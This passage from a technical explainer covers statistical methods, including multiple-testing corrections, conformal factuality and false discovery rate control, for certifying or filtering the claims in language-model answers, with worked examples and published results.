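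Choosing Holm's method over Bonferroni's can change a decision. *StepCOPS* (2026) describes a method for certifying minimum scores for competing language-model policies. In its worked example, 24 tests share a 5% error limit, and nine pass under Bonferroni. The tenth-smallest p-value, 0.002885, is above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.002083 but below Holm's threshold at that step, 0.003333. It belongs to the policy with the highest certified minimum, so switching to Holm changes which policy wins.

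These corrections have the opposite effect in an audit, where Bonferroni limits the chance of flagging any true claim. The checker then needs stronger evidence to flag a claim, so more false claims pass. Li and colleagues correct in this direction because their method flags an answer if any one of several uncertainty scores looks suspicious, and each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm. A publisher who wants to keep false claims out has to apply the correction when certifying claims.

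### From a checker's score to a p-value

The p-value for certification comes from ranking a claim's score among those of N known false claims:

p = (1 + number of known false claims that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

The ten p-values in the table could have come from comparing each claim's score with the scores of 999 known false claims. None of the false claims scored as high as claim 1, three scored as high as claim 2, and 619 scored as high as claim 10. A new false claim from the same source as the 999 has at most a 5% chance of getting a p-value of 0.05 or less, however good the checker is, but a poor checker certifies fewer true claims.

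Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied this method in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* as a way to find data points that do not belong with a clean reference set. In certification, the reference set consists of false claims, and the outliers to be found are true claims.

With N known false claims, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (N + 1). Longer texts require smaller p-values, and therefore more known false claims. For a text with 60 claims, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.05 / 60, or 1/1,200, so N must be at least 1,199. With only 1,000 known false claims, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, which is too large for the system to certify anything. Holm doesn't help, because its first step uses the same threshold. If 5% of claims are false, finding 1,199 false ones means labelling about 24,000 claims, or 400 texts of 60 claims each.

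Even with 1,199 false claims, a new claim must score higher than all of them to pass at the first step. One true claim that annotators mislabelled as false could therefore block most of the text if its score is very high. Calibrating on whole answers instead of single claims is one way around the shortage of labels.

The guarantee also holds only on average over calibration sets, so a particular publisher may have an unlucky one. Bates and colleagues give the exact distribution of the real error rate. It implies that with 1,199 known false claims and a threshold of 1/1,200, about 13.5% of calibration sets would let false claims through at more than twice the intended rate. They also offer adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 known false claims, one version raises the smallest p-value from about 0.001 to about 0.0046. Certifying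 any claim in a 60-claim text with that version would require roughly 5,500 known false claims.

Testing every claim against the same calibration set makes the p-values slightly dependent on one another. Bates and colleagues show that this dependence can raise the error rate of Fisher's combination test, a standard way of pooling p-values. For large samples with three times as many new cases as calibration cases, the rate rises from the intended 5% to 20.5%. Bonferroni and Holm avoid this problem because they remain valid under any dependence between p-values.

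### What strictness costs in a text of 60 claims

The checker in the 60-claim example catches 90% of false claims, which leaves a 26% chance that at least one survives. To bring that chance down to 5%, the miss rate m has to satisfy

1 − (1 − 0.05 × m)⁶⁰ = 0.05,

which gives m = 1.7%. The checker would have to catch about 98.3% of false claims, far more than the systems that Zheng and colleagues tested.

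Bonferroni is about 20 times stricter still, allowing a miss rate of only 0.083%, because it does not depend on the base rate and has to hold even for a text in which all 60 claims are false. A publisher who is sure that only 5% of claims are false could use the looser threshold of 1.7%. But if the base rate then rose to 30%, for instance because the model was writing about less familiar subjects, the chance that at least one false claim survives would rise from 5% to 27%, compared with 1.5% under Bonferroni.

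How many true claims a stricter test rejects depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones. As an illustration, suppose the scores of true claims and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, with the gap between the curves set to match the example checker.

| Threshold | False claims missed | Chance that any false claim survives | True claims kept, out of 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
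| As in the example | 10% | 26% | 54 |
| Each claim tested at 5% | 5% | 14% | 51 |
| Set for a 5% chance overall | 1.7% | 5% | 45 |
| Bonferroni | 0.083% | 0.25% | 24 |

Under these assumptions, the Bonferroni correction removes more than half of the true claims. The remaining text very likely contains no false claims, but it may no longer answer the reader's question.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows a similar trade-off in a system that answers only some questions and must keep its error rate within a limit in every group of questions. On the ARC benchmark, the Bonferroni correction divided the permitted error by five, but the system never broke the limit in 500 trials, with or without the correction. On MMLU-Pro, which covers 57 subjects, dropping the correction raised the rate of violations from 0.6% to 14.0%.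 The system was hardly usable there in any case, because it answered fewer than 2% of the questions.

### A verdict on the whole text needs no correction

These corrections are for a system that keeps the claims that pass and drops the rest. If the system instead accepts the whole text only when every claim passes, testing each claim at the 5% level is enough to ensure that a text with a false claim has at most a 5% chance of passing. This holds for any number of claims and any dependence between them.

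Berger (1980; journal version 1982), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, proved the result for products that have to meet several standards. His example is upholstery fabric with nine standards, for properties such as strength, colorfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests. If the colors fade too easily, the buyer can accept the fabric only if it wrongly passes the fading test, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other eight tests can only reduce the chance of acceptance.

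The same argument works for a text. If claim 17 is false, the system cannot accept the text unless claim 17 passes. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. The null hypothesis is a union (claim 1 is false, or claim 2 is false, and so on), and the system rejects it only in the intersection, where every single test succeeds. The risk is highest when one claim is false and all the others pass easily. Several false claims make a wrong acceptance much less likely, but they make it more likely that a system which keeps the passing claims will keep a false one. If the tests are independent and true claims always pass, the chances are these:

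| False claims in the text | Keep passing claims: at least one false claim kept | All or nothing: text accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 40% | almost zero |

In an all-or-nothing test, the largest p-value decides the verdict. The list of ten p-values fails because its largest is 0.62. If an editor deletes the three claims with p-values above 0.05, the guarantee for the whole text no longer applies to what remains, because the editor kept only the claims that passed. The editor then needs a correction such as Holm's.

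The FDA makes the same distinction for drug trials. A migraine drug may have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Such a trial needs no correction for testing two outcomes, because the drug must pass both tests to succeed. If a burn drug can succeed by either closing wounds faster or reducing scars, its trial does need a correction, because it has two chances of a false success.

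Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that a correction is also inappropriate if each result supports a conclusion only about its own hypothesis. This applies to a reader who consults a long report for one drug dose, chosen before seeing any results. If the dose is wrong, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many other claims the system tested. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes a similar point about testing which passages a model has memorized. One control sample can be used for thousands of passages, and the guarantee holds for each passage, but it does not limit the chance of a mistake somewhere among them. A publisher who promises that an edited text contains nothing false is vouching for all its claims together, so the FWER is the relevant rate.

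The all-or-nothing test has low power, meaning that it rejects many wholly true texts. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) shows that when every test must succeed, the rate that needs adjusting is the type II error rate, the chance of missing a real success. In the 60-claim example, if each true claim has a 95% chance of passing and the results are independent, only 4.6% of wholly true texts pass. For 80% of them to pass, each true claim would need a 99.6% chance. The test rejects fewer wholly true texts if true claims tend to pass or fail together.

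Drug trials face this problem with as few as two outcomes. If two independent outcomes each have an 80% chance of showing a real effect, the chance that both do is 64%. The FDA recommends larger trials to make up for the loss, and rejects relaxing the significance level for each outcome to 6% or 7%. It also advises caution about requiring success on more than two outcomes.

The 5% limit applies to the share of flawed texts that the system accepts. The share of accepted texts that are flawed can be higher. Suppose a checker passes 5% of false claims and 95% of true ones, and 5% of all claims are false. The system would accept about one 60-claim text in 400, and 15% of the accepted texts would still contain a false claim. That share is high even though the system accepts fewer than one flawed text in 2,000, because flawed texts outnumber wholly true ones by about 21 to 1 and the system also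 rejects most of the true ones.

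## Setting the threshold on whole answers so that no false claim passes

Bonferroni and Holm test each claim separately, and for a text of 60 claims they need well over a thousand known false claims for calibration. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced an alternative called conformal factuality, which treats each labelled answer as a single example and sets one threshold for all the claims in it. The user chooses an error target, and the method deletes the low-scoring claims from each new answer. With a target of 10%, the remaining claims are all true in at least 90% of answers.

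### Finding the threshold

The method has four steps:

1. Annotators label every claim in n answers as true or false, and the checker scores every claim.
2. For each answer, the user notes the highest score that the checker gave to a false claim. An answer with no false claims gets a value below any possible score.
3. The user sorts these n values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value in position k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error target.
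4. In each new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the threshold.

The highest false score matters because it is the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim from that answer.

Suppose there are 19 labelled answers and the error target is 10%, so k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. Two of the answers contain no false claims. In the other 17, the highest-scoring false claims have scores of 0.12, 0.21, 0.28, 0.33, 0.37, 0.41, 0.46, 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61, 0.66, 0.70, 0.74, 0.79, 0.83 and 0.92. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 values, which is 0.83. This threshold would have removed every false claim from 18 of the 19 answers. If a new answer has six claims with scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.72 and 0.40, the system keeps only the first three, which score above the threshold.

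With a 5% target, k is 19 and the threshold rises to 0.92, so the system keeps only one of the six claims. With a 4% target, k is 20, but there are only 19 values, so no threshold is high enough and the system has to delete every claim. For a target of α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 labelled answers, which is 9 for a 10% target and 99 for a 1% target, however many claims each answer contains.

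Annotators don't need to label every claim. They can start with the highest-scoring claim in each answer and work down until they reach a false one, because the claims below it don't affect the threshold. But as with single claims, mislabelling one high-scoring true claim as false can raise the threshold a lot, especially in a small calibration set.

### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled answers and the new answer is equally likely. This is true, for example, if all the questions come at random from the same pool and the same system answers and checks them.

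Under this assumption, the new answer's highest false score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks among the 20 answers. The probability that its rank is 18 or lower is 18/20, or 90%. In that case, every false claim in the new answer scores at or below the threshold, so the system deletes them all. With n answers besides the new one, the same argument gives a probability of k / (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up. If no two values are tied, this probability exceeds 1 − α by less than 1 / (n + 1). Ties can only raise the probability that the system deletes every false claim.

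Dependence between claims in the same answer doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof uses only one number per answer and never combines the probabilities of separate errors. If a model misreads a source and makes five false claims as a result, only the highest-scoring of the five counts, both in the calibration set and in the new answer. For a given number of errors, clustering in fewer answers can even help, because more answers then have no false claims, which tends to lower the threshold. Dependence between answers can be a problem, however, since nineteen answers about one company would be a poor guide to answers about another.

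As with p-values for single claims, the guarantee holds no matter how poor the checker is. But if the checker's scores were random, the system would have to delete nearly everything to meet the guarantee.

In the bell-curve example from the previous section, a threshold that allowed a 5% chance of any false claim passing kept 45 of the 57 true claims, while Bonferroni kept 24. But the publisher had to know the share of false claims to set that threshold. Conformal factuality finds roughly the same threshold without a separate estimate, because the labelled answers already reflect that share. Unlike Bonferroni, conformal factuality loses its guarantee if the model starts making more errors.

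Like the guarantee for single claims, the 90% is an average over calibration sets. With 19 calibration answers, about 8% of sets would give a threshold that leaves a false claim in more than 20% of new answers. With 999, the share of new answers left with no false claim would usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

### The first experiments

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three datasets: requests for biographies from Min and colleagues' study, real Google searches (Natural Questions), and competition maths problems (MATH). They labelled the claims themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. They counted subjective claims as acceptable and unverifiable ones as errors. GPT-4 also split the answers into claims and rewrote the surviving claims as prose, so the guarantee for the final text assumes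 that the rewriting adds and removes nothing.

The best scores came from comparing each claim with five new GPT-4 answers to the same question. The table gives approximate results for this method.

| Dataset | Answers with no false claim, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 80% | half |
| Google searches | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Mathematics | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

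To check that the method met its targets, the researchers split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of answers without a false claim averaged very close to the target. It varied between splits with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, which is unsurprising with only 25 answers in each half.

One mathematics problem was to evaluate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, which equals i. GPT-4 wrongly evaluated the middle term as i and answered 3i. The filter removed that step and the conclusion, leaving the reader to finish evaluating i + i⁻²⁵ + i. The loss was greater in the biographies. GPT-4 listed four people in an answer about the name John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes.

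### An average over all questions

The guarantee is an average over all questions. If half of the questions are easy and their filtered answers contain no false claims, the method can leave a false claim in 20% of the answers to the hard questions and still meet a 10% target. A publisher who writes mostly about hard subjects would get much less protection than the target suggests.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) cites earlier proofs that an exact guarantee for every individual question is impossible without further assumptions. The paper's own method adapts the threshold to features of the question, but it guarantees only that a set of sampled answers contains at least one correct answer, which is of limited use to someone judging a single long text.

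A more modest aim is to make the guarantee hold within groups of questions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) calibrate the threshold over groups the user defines in advance, and adjust the claim scores to improve the filtering. They also let the promised probability vary by question. A hard question might then get a fuller answer with a 70% guarantee instead of a nearly empty one with a 90% guarantee.

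In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) adapt the threshold to each question without predefined groups. They train a small neural network on one part of the labelled data to predict, from a question's wording, how strict its threshold should be. They then rescale the scores by that prediction and find the threshold by rank on a second part of the data. The overall guarantee holds even if the network predicts badly, because the second part is still exchangeable with new answers, but reliability then varies more between types of question.

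The test used 300 texts in each of eight categories, with GPT-4o labelling the claims. The target was for 80% of texts to contain no false claims. With a single threshold, the share for texts by the model Mistral 7B ranged from 73% for landmarks to 86% for inventions. For Gemma 3 12B, it ranged from 65% for artworks to 88% for films. The table shows the average distance from 80% across the eight categories.

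| Method | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all | 3.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Adaptive, without category labels | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Cherian and colleagues, with category labels | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Separate threshold for each category | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Cherian and colleagues' method was conservative, with shares slightly above 80% in every category. The adaptive method's results varied more across random splits of the data than the single threshold's did.

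Adapting the threshold moved deletions from one category to another but did not reduce the total. With either a single threshold or the adaptive method, the filter removed between 78% and 92% of the claims in each category, including about four-fifths of the true claims. On average, fewer than five claims per text remained. At the same target, Mohri and Hashimoto removed only half the claims from GPT-4's biographies. The two studies used different models, topics and scores, so it is hard to say why the results differ, but weak scores are a likely cause. The best score that Rubashevskii and colleagues tested was derived from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and it was only moderately good at picking out false claims.

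### Deleting a step that later steps need

Deleting one step from an argument can make the rest meaningless, which usually doesn't happen when one fact is deleted from a biography. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a problem about points on a straight line. The first step works out the slope, the second writes the slope in another way, and the third sets the two expressions equal. The ordinary filter deleted the second step and kept the third. Every remaining claim was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

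They therefore set a stricter standard, coherent factuality, under which each claim must follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. GPT-4o draws a dependency graph linking each claim to the earlier claims it relies on. For any threshold, the filter deletes the low-scoring claims and then any claim that relies on a deleted one. To calibrate, they find the threshold at which each labelled answer's surviving claims first stop forming a sound argument, and then choose the final threshold from these values by rank, as before. The same proof applies because each answer still has only one such value.

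On the MATH problems, about 90% of the filtered answers met this standard, with close to 80% of the claims kept. A simpler approach is to run the ordinary filter and then delete the claims left without support. This also produces coherent answers, but it tends to exceed the target and so deletes more claims than necessary.

The coherent fragments were also more useful to a model. GPT got 28% of the problems wrong on its own, 26% wrong when it was asked to complete fragments from the ordinary filter, and 10% wrong when it was asked to complete fragments that the coherent filter had produced at a 5% target.

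The main weakness is the graph, which GPT-4o had trouble drawing for long answers with many claims, where a publisher would most need it. The graphs for biographies made no sense, though a list of separate facts has few connections to graph.

In *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply the threshold while the model is still writing. After each step, a trained model scores the risk that the argument so far contains an error. A length penalty is meant to keep this score rising as the argument grows, and the system stops as soon as the score crosses the threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers score each flawed calibration argument at its first false step.

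With a 90% target on three datasets, 90% to 92% of the arguments contained no false step, but the system kept only 25% to 35% of the steps. It kept 35% on MATH, far below the 80% that Rubin-Toles and colleagues report, although the scoring and data splits also differed. Stopping early discards every later step, including true ones that do not depend on the error.

Stopping early led to better final answers than pruning a finished argument. Wang and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 8B and an 80% target. Pruning corrected 12% of the wrong answers but made 70% of the right ones wrong. With early stopping, those figures were 43% and 16%.

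They also offer the opposite guarantee, that the output contains every true step. With a 90% target, this version let through an average of about one false step for every two arguments. It suits a reader who will check the argument anyway and mainly wants to avoid losing anything important.

### Empty answers

An answer with no claims contains no false claims, so the method counts it as a success. If the filter removes every claim from 80% of answers and a quarter of the rest still contain a false claim, the success rate is 80% + (20% × 75%) = 95%. A reader who sees only the non-empty answers would see a false claim in one out of four.

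Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, examined this problem in March 2026. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model writes its answer from documents it has been given, and they always supplied a document that contained the answer or enough information to work it out. They used about 600 biographies, 1,050 mathematics problems and 1,000 search questions, and 13 open models from four families. GPT-5 nano labelled the claims. On a sample of 200 claims, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. The study adds four measures to the usual success rate:

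- The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the share of non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is true.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of filtered answers that still contain enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share, but only among answers that contained enough information before filtering, which separates the filter's failures from the writer's.

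At high targets, few true claims survived under any scoring method. Scoring the claims with a larger model did not reliably help, and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter one. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a document supports a statement matched or beat the large language models with less than a hundredth of the computing. On mathematics, the language models kept more of the true claims.

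Rehman and Yeh (September 2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give detailed figures for a harder setting, in which the system searches up to three times and uses what it finds in one search to write the next query. They tested it on 60 questions from each of three datasets, using 30 to set the threshold and 30 to test it, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. Before filtering, 56% to 76% of answers had support for every claim, depending on the model and dataset. With a 95% target, this rose to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but that counts empty answers as successes. The table shows what readers would get at that target.

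| Model and dataset | Non-empty answers | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0% | 8.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9% | 14.9% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4% | 28.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

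For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, stricter filtering did little for the reader. Raising the target from 80% to 95% cut the share of answers that were non-empty from 65% to 10%, but the share of non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%.

The small calibration sets explain part of this. With 30 answers and a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30, so the threshold is the highest score of any false claim in the calibration set. One false claim with an unusually high score is then enough to remove every claim from most new answers. The rounding also raises the real target to 30/31, or 96.8%, which is close to the success rates that Rehman and Yeh observed. The figures for GPT-4o-mini's non-empty answers are rough, because 10% of 30 test answers is only three. With a 90% target, 32% to 78% of answers were non-empty and the system kept 20% to 60% of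 the claims.

Repeated searching was probably not the cause. Llama's results on HotpotQA were similar with a single search, with 21% of answers non-empty at the 95% target.

An empty answer is arguably appropriate when the scores cannot separate true claims from false ones, and the system can pass those questions to a person. This works if most answers are non-empty, but at a non-empty rate of 10%, the person has to handle 90% of the questions. A vendor that quotes a success rate should therefore also report the non-empty rate.

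The same caution applies if a publisher accepts a text only when every claim scores above the threshold. If the target is 10% and the publisher accepts 20% of texts, up to half of the accepted texts could still contain a false claim.

### When new answers differ from the calibration answers

The proof fails if the new answers come from a different source. If a new model's errors are more convincing, its false claims get higher scores, and the highest-scoring false claim will exceed the old threshold in more than 10% of answers.

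Chen and colleagues tested this on answers from small open models. They set the threshold once with calibration data from the same model and once with the GPT-4 data that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. With the GPT-4 data, the share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was largest in mathematics. Some of the scores based on document support still met the target on Qwen3-4B's answers, but only by deleting many more true claims, and they missed it on Llama 3.2 3B's answers.

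In a second test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones, called distractors. GPT-5 nano wrote these to resemble mistakes a model might make, and the researchers kept only those that a model judged it could have produced itself. The success rate fell sharply as the share of distractors rose. In mathematics, where changing one number can make a step false, the drop was already sharp at 10%.

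Adding distractors to the calibration set as well can restore the guarantee. With 25% distractors in the test answers, including 10% in the calibration set was not enough, but including 25% brought the success rate back to the target. This raised the threshold so much that the non-empty rate fell steeply, because the scores did not separate the distractors from true claims.

The distractor test is severe, since an ordinary change of model would rarely turn a quarter of the true claims into convincing false ones. It more closely resembles someone planting false information in the sources. The first test is more relevant to everyday use, because firms change their models often. A publisher who relies on this method needs new labelled answers whenever the model, the extractor or the checker changes, and a regular sample of recent answers to detect slower changes. Rubashevskii and colleagues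 mention, as related work, another approach that gives more weight to the calibration answers most like the new ones.

### Answers longer than the calibration set

The guarantee can fail for answers longer than those used to set the threshold, even if the model and the subject stay the same. A longer answer usually contains more false claims, so at least one is more likely to score above the threshold. Suppose a publisher uses 10-claim answers to set a threshold that lets a false claim through in 10% of them, and each claim has the same small chance of being false and scoring above the threshold. If errors are independent, an answer r times as long has a 0.9ʳ probability of keeping no false claims.

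| Claims in the new answer | Chance that a false claim survives |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 60 | 47% |
| 200 | 88% |

These figures are calculated, not measured, and Chen and colleagues did not test a shift in length. The increase would be smaller if errors cluster, and could be larger if the model makes more errors towards the end of a long text, as Min and colleagues found in biographies. A threshold set on 60-claim answers is needlessly strict for 10-claim answers. It would leave a false claim in only 1.7% of them, but would also remove more true claims than necessary.

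Mixing lengths in the calibration set brings the average error rate back to the target, but long answers still let a false claim through more often than short ones. If half of all answers have 10 claims and half have 60, a 10% target leaves a false claim in about 3% of the short answers and 17% of the long ones. Setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths would correct this, if each range has enough labelled answers.

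If a report is much longer than anything in the calibration set, a publisher could split it into sections about as long as the labelled answers and filter each one separately. To keep the chance of an error anywhere in six sections to 10%, the target for each section must be 1.67%, which requires at least 59 labelled answers for calibration. This is Bonferroni's correction again, with six sections in place of 60 claims. It works only if the sections resemble the calibration answers, and a passage from the middle of a report may be quite unlike a short answer to a question.

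## Allowing a limited share of false claims

A long report with one minor error is often still useful, and a rule that allows no false claims can remove many true ones. In the 60-claim example, Bonferroni's correction removed 33 of the 57 true claims to guard against an average of three false ones. A more lenient rule limits the share of kept claims that are false. The usual version keeps the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average of this share over many texts, at or below a chosen level such as 5%.

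The rule has an effect only if the limit is below the model's own error rate. If 5% of a model's claims are false, its unedited text already meets a 5% limit. In the investment reports, 15.8% of the cited claims lacked full support. Meeting a 5% limit there would mean finding and removing nearly three-quarters of that 15.8%.

### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

Benjamini and Hochberg's 1995 paper, which defined the FDR, also gave a procedure for controlling it. For n claims and a 5% limit, it has four steps:

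1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the claim in position k the threshold k × 0.05 / n.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Certify that claim and every claim before it.

The table applies this to the ten p-values from the section on stricter testing. The last column is for the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, a more cautious version.

| Claim | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold |
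|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

Claim 6 is the last one to meet its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, so the procedure certifies six claims, compared with two each for Bonferroni and Holm. A claim can be certified even if it misses its own threshold. If claim 5 had a p-value of 0.026, above its threshold of 0.025, the procedure would still certify it because claim 6 meets its threshold.

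The thresholds come from a cautious estimate of the share of certified claims that are false. Suppose the system certifies every claim with a p-value of at most t. Each false claim passes with probability at most t, and there are at most n false claims, so on average no more than n × t of them pass. If k claims pass, the estimated false share is n × t / k. For the first six claims this is 10 × 0.027 / 6, or 4.5%. For the first seven it is 10 × 0.041 / 7, or 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% limit. The procedure certifies as many claims as it can while keeping the estimate within that limit.

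If the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most 5% times the fraction of claims that are false. In the 60-claim example, with bell-curve scores and 5% of claims false, Benjamini-Hochberg would keep about 50 of the 57 true claims, with an FDR of 0.25%. The chance that any false claim survives would be about 12%. The advantage over Bonferroni grows with the length of the text. With 600 claims, Benjamini-Hochberg would still keep about 88% of the true claims, while Bonferroni would keep about 20%.

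Benjamini-Hochberg also needs fewer labelled examples than Bonferroni. Bonferroni needs at least 1,199 known false claims to certify any of the claims in a text of 60. Benjamini-Hochberg can certify 50 of the 60 with as few as 23 known false claims, provided that all 50 score higher than all 23.

A weakness of the procedure is that adding obvious truths makes it easier for doubtful claims to pass. Suppose a writer pads the ten-claim text with ten more claims that are plainly true, each with a p-value of 0.001. The thresholds then rise in steps of 0.05 / 20, and claim 7 moves to position 17, where the threshold is 0.0425. Its p-value of 0.041 was too high before the padding, but now it passes. The share of false claims in the whole text may well be lower, but the reader has no better evidence for claim 7 than before.

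### A version for dependent errors

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee also holds under some kinds of positive dependence between p-values, but it can fail under other kinds of correlation. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed in 2001 that the procedure is safe under any dependence if the user divides every threshold by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

For ten claims this sum is 2.93, and for 60 claims it is 4.68. In the table, only claim 1 meets its reduced threshold, so the procedure certifies one claim.

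That is fewer than the two that Holm certifies, even though Holm gives a stronger guarantee that also holds under any dependence. For ten claims, the Benjamini-Yekutieli thresholds are lower than Bonferroni's at the first two positions and higher from the third onward. Benjamini-Yekutieli therefore helps when many claims have strong evidence, but can do worse than Holm when only a few do.

### When the scores are weak

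The figure of 50 true claims out of 57 depends on a good checker. A common measure of a score's quality is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. The bell curves in the example imply an AUROC of 0.98, whereas the best scores in one of the studies below had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.82.

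With an AUROC of 0.82 and the same bell-curve assumption, Benjamini-Hochberg would keep only about 5 of the 57 true claims. But keeping all 60 claims would meet the 5% limit on average, since only 5% of them are false. Like Bonferroni, Benjamini-Hochberg does not take this into account, because its p-values do not measure how common false claims are.

Calibrating on whole labelled answers uses the base rate, as it did for conformal factuality. The user would look for a threshold at which the average share of false claims in the labelled answers is low enough. But this share is harder to calibrate than the presence of any false claim, because raising the threshold can increase the share.

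### Why a higher threshold can raise the false share

Suppose an answer has five claims, and the only false one has the second-highest score.

| Threshold | Claims kept | False claims kept | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.65 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.92 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Each rise in the threshold up to 0.85 removes a true claim, so the false one makes up a larger share of what remains. The answer contains a false claim until the threshold passes that claim's score, and none after that.

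Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, is a general method for limiting an average loss. It adds the losses of the n labelled answers to the worst possible loss for the new answer, then divides by n + 1. The user chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the result within the limit. For the false share, the worst loss is 1. With 19 answers and a 10% limit, the 19 false shares can add up to at most 1, an average of 5.3%. With 999 answers, the average can be as high as 9.9%. The proof assumes that raising the threshold never increases any answer's loss, but raising it can increase an answer's false share.

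*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by starting from the strictest threshold, lowering it step by step, and stopping before the first one that breaks the limit. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the adjusted average false share is 2% at a threshold of 0.95, 6% at 0.90, 11% at 0.85 and 8% at 0.80. The ordinary method would choose 0.80. The new one stops at 0.90 and so never reaches 0.80, where the lower false share may be due to luck in the calibration set.

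An older solution replaces each answer's share of false claims at a given threshold with the highest share it reaches at that threshold or any stricter one. For the five-claim answer, this would count the share at a threshold of 0.50 as 50% instead of 20%. The replacement makes the proof valid again but deletes many more claims than necessary. Prinster and colleagues apply the same adjustment to the average over all the answers, where peaks in different answers partly average out.

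The method's guarantee is weaker than the one for conformal factuality. The average false share is at most the target plus K × ε, where K is the fastest rate at which an answer's false share changes with the threshold, and ε measures how far the chosen threshold moves if one calibration answer is replaced by another. An answer's false share jumps as claims are removed, so K can be very large, which makes the bound loose. The case for using the method on claims therefore rests mainly on experimental results.

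### The test on medical questions

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on MedLFQA, a collection of 4,851 medical questions that includes ordinary health searches and questions about medicines. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers, GPT-4o split them into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by whether a reference answer supported it. Each claim's score was the model's stated confidence in it.

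They set the threshold on 70% of the data and tested it on the rest, for 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, averaging the results over 25 random splits. The average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit for every limit tested. At each limit, the method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more. The first alternative was the older solution of using each answer's highest false share. The second, Learn Then Test, treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis and tests it with a correction for multiple testing.

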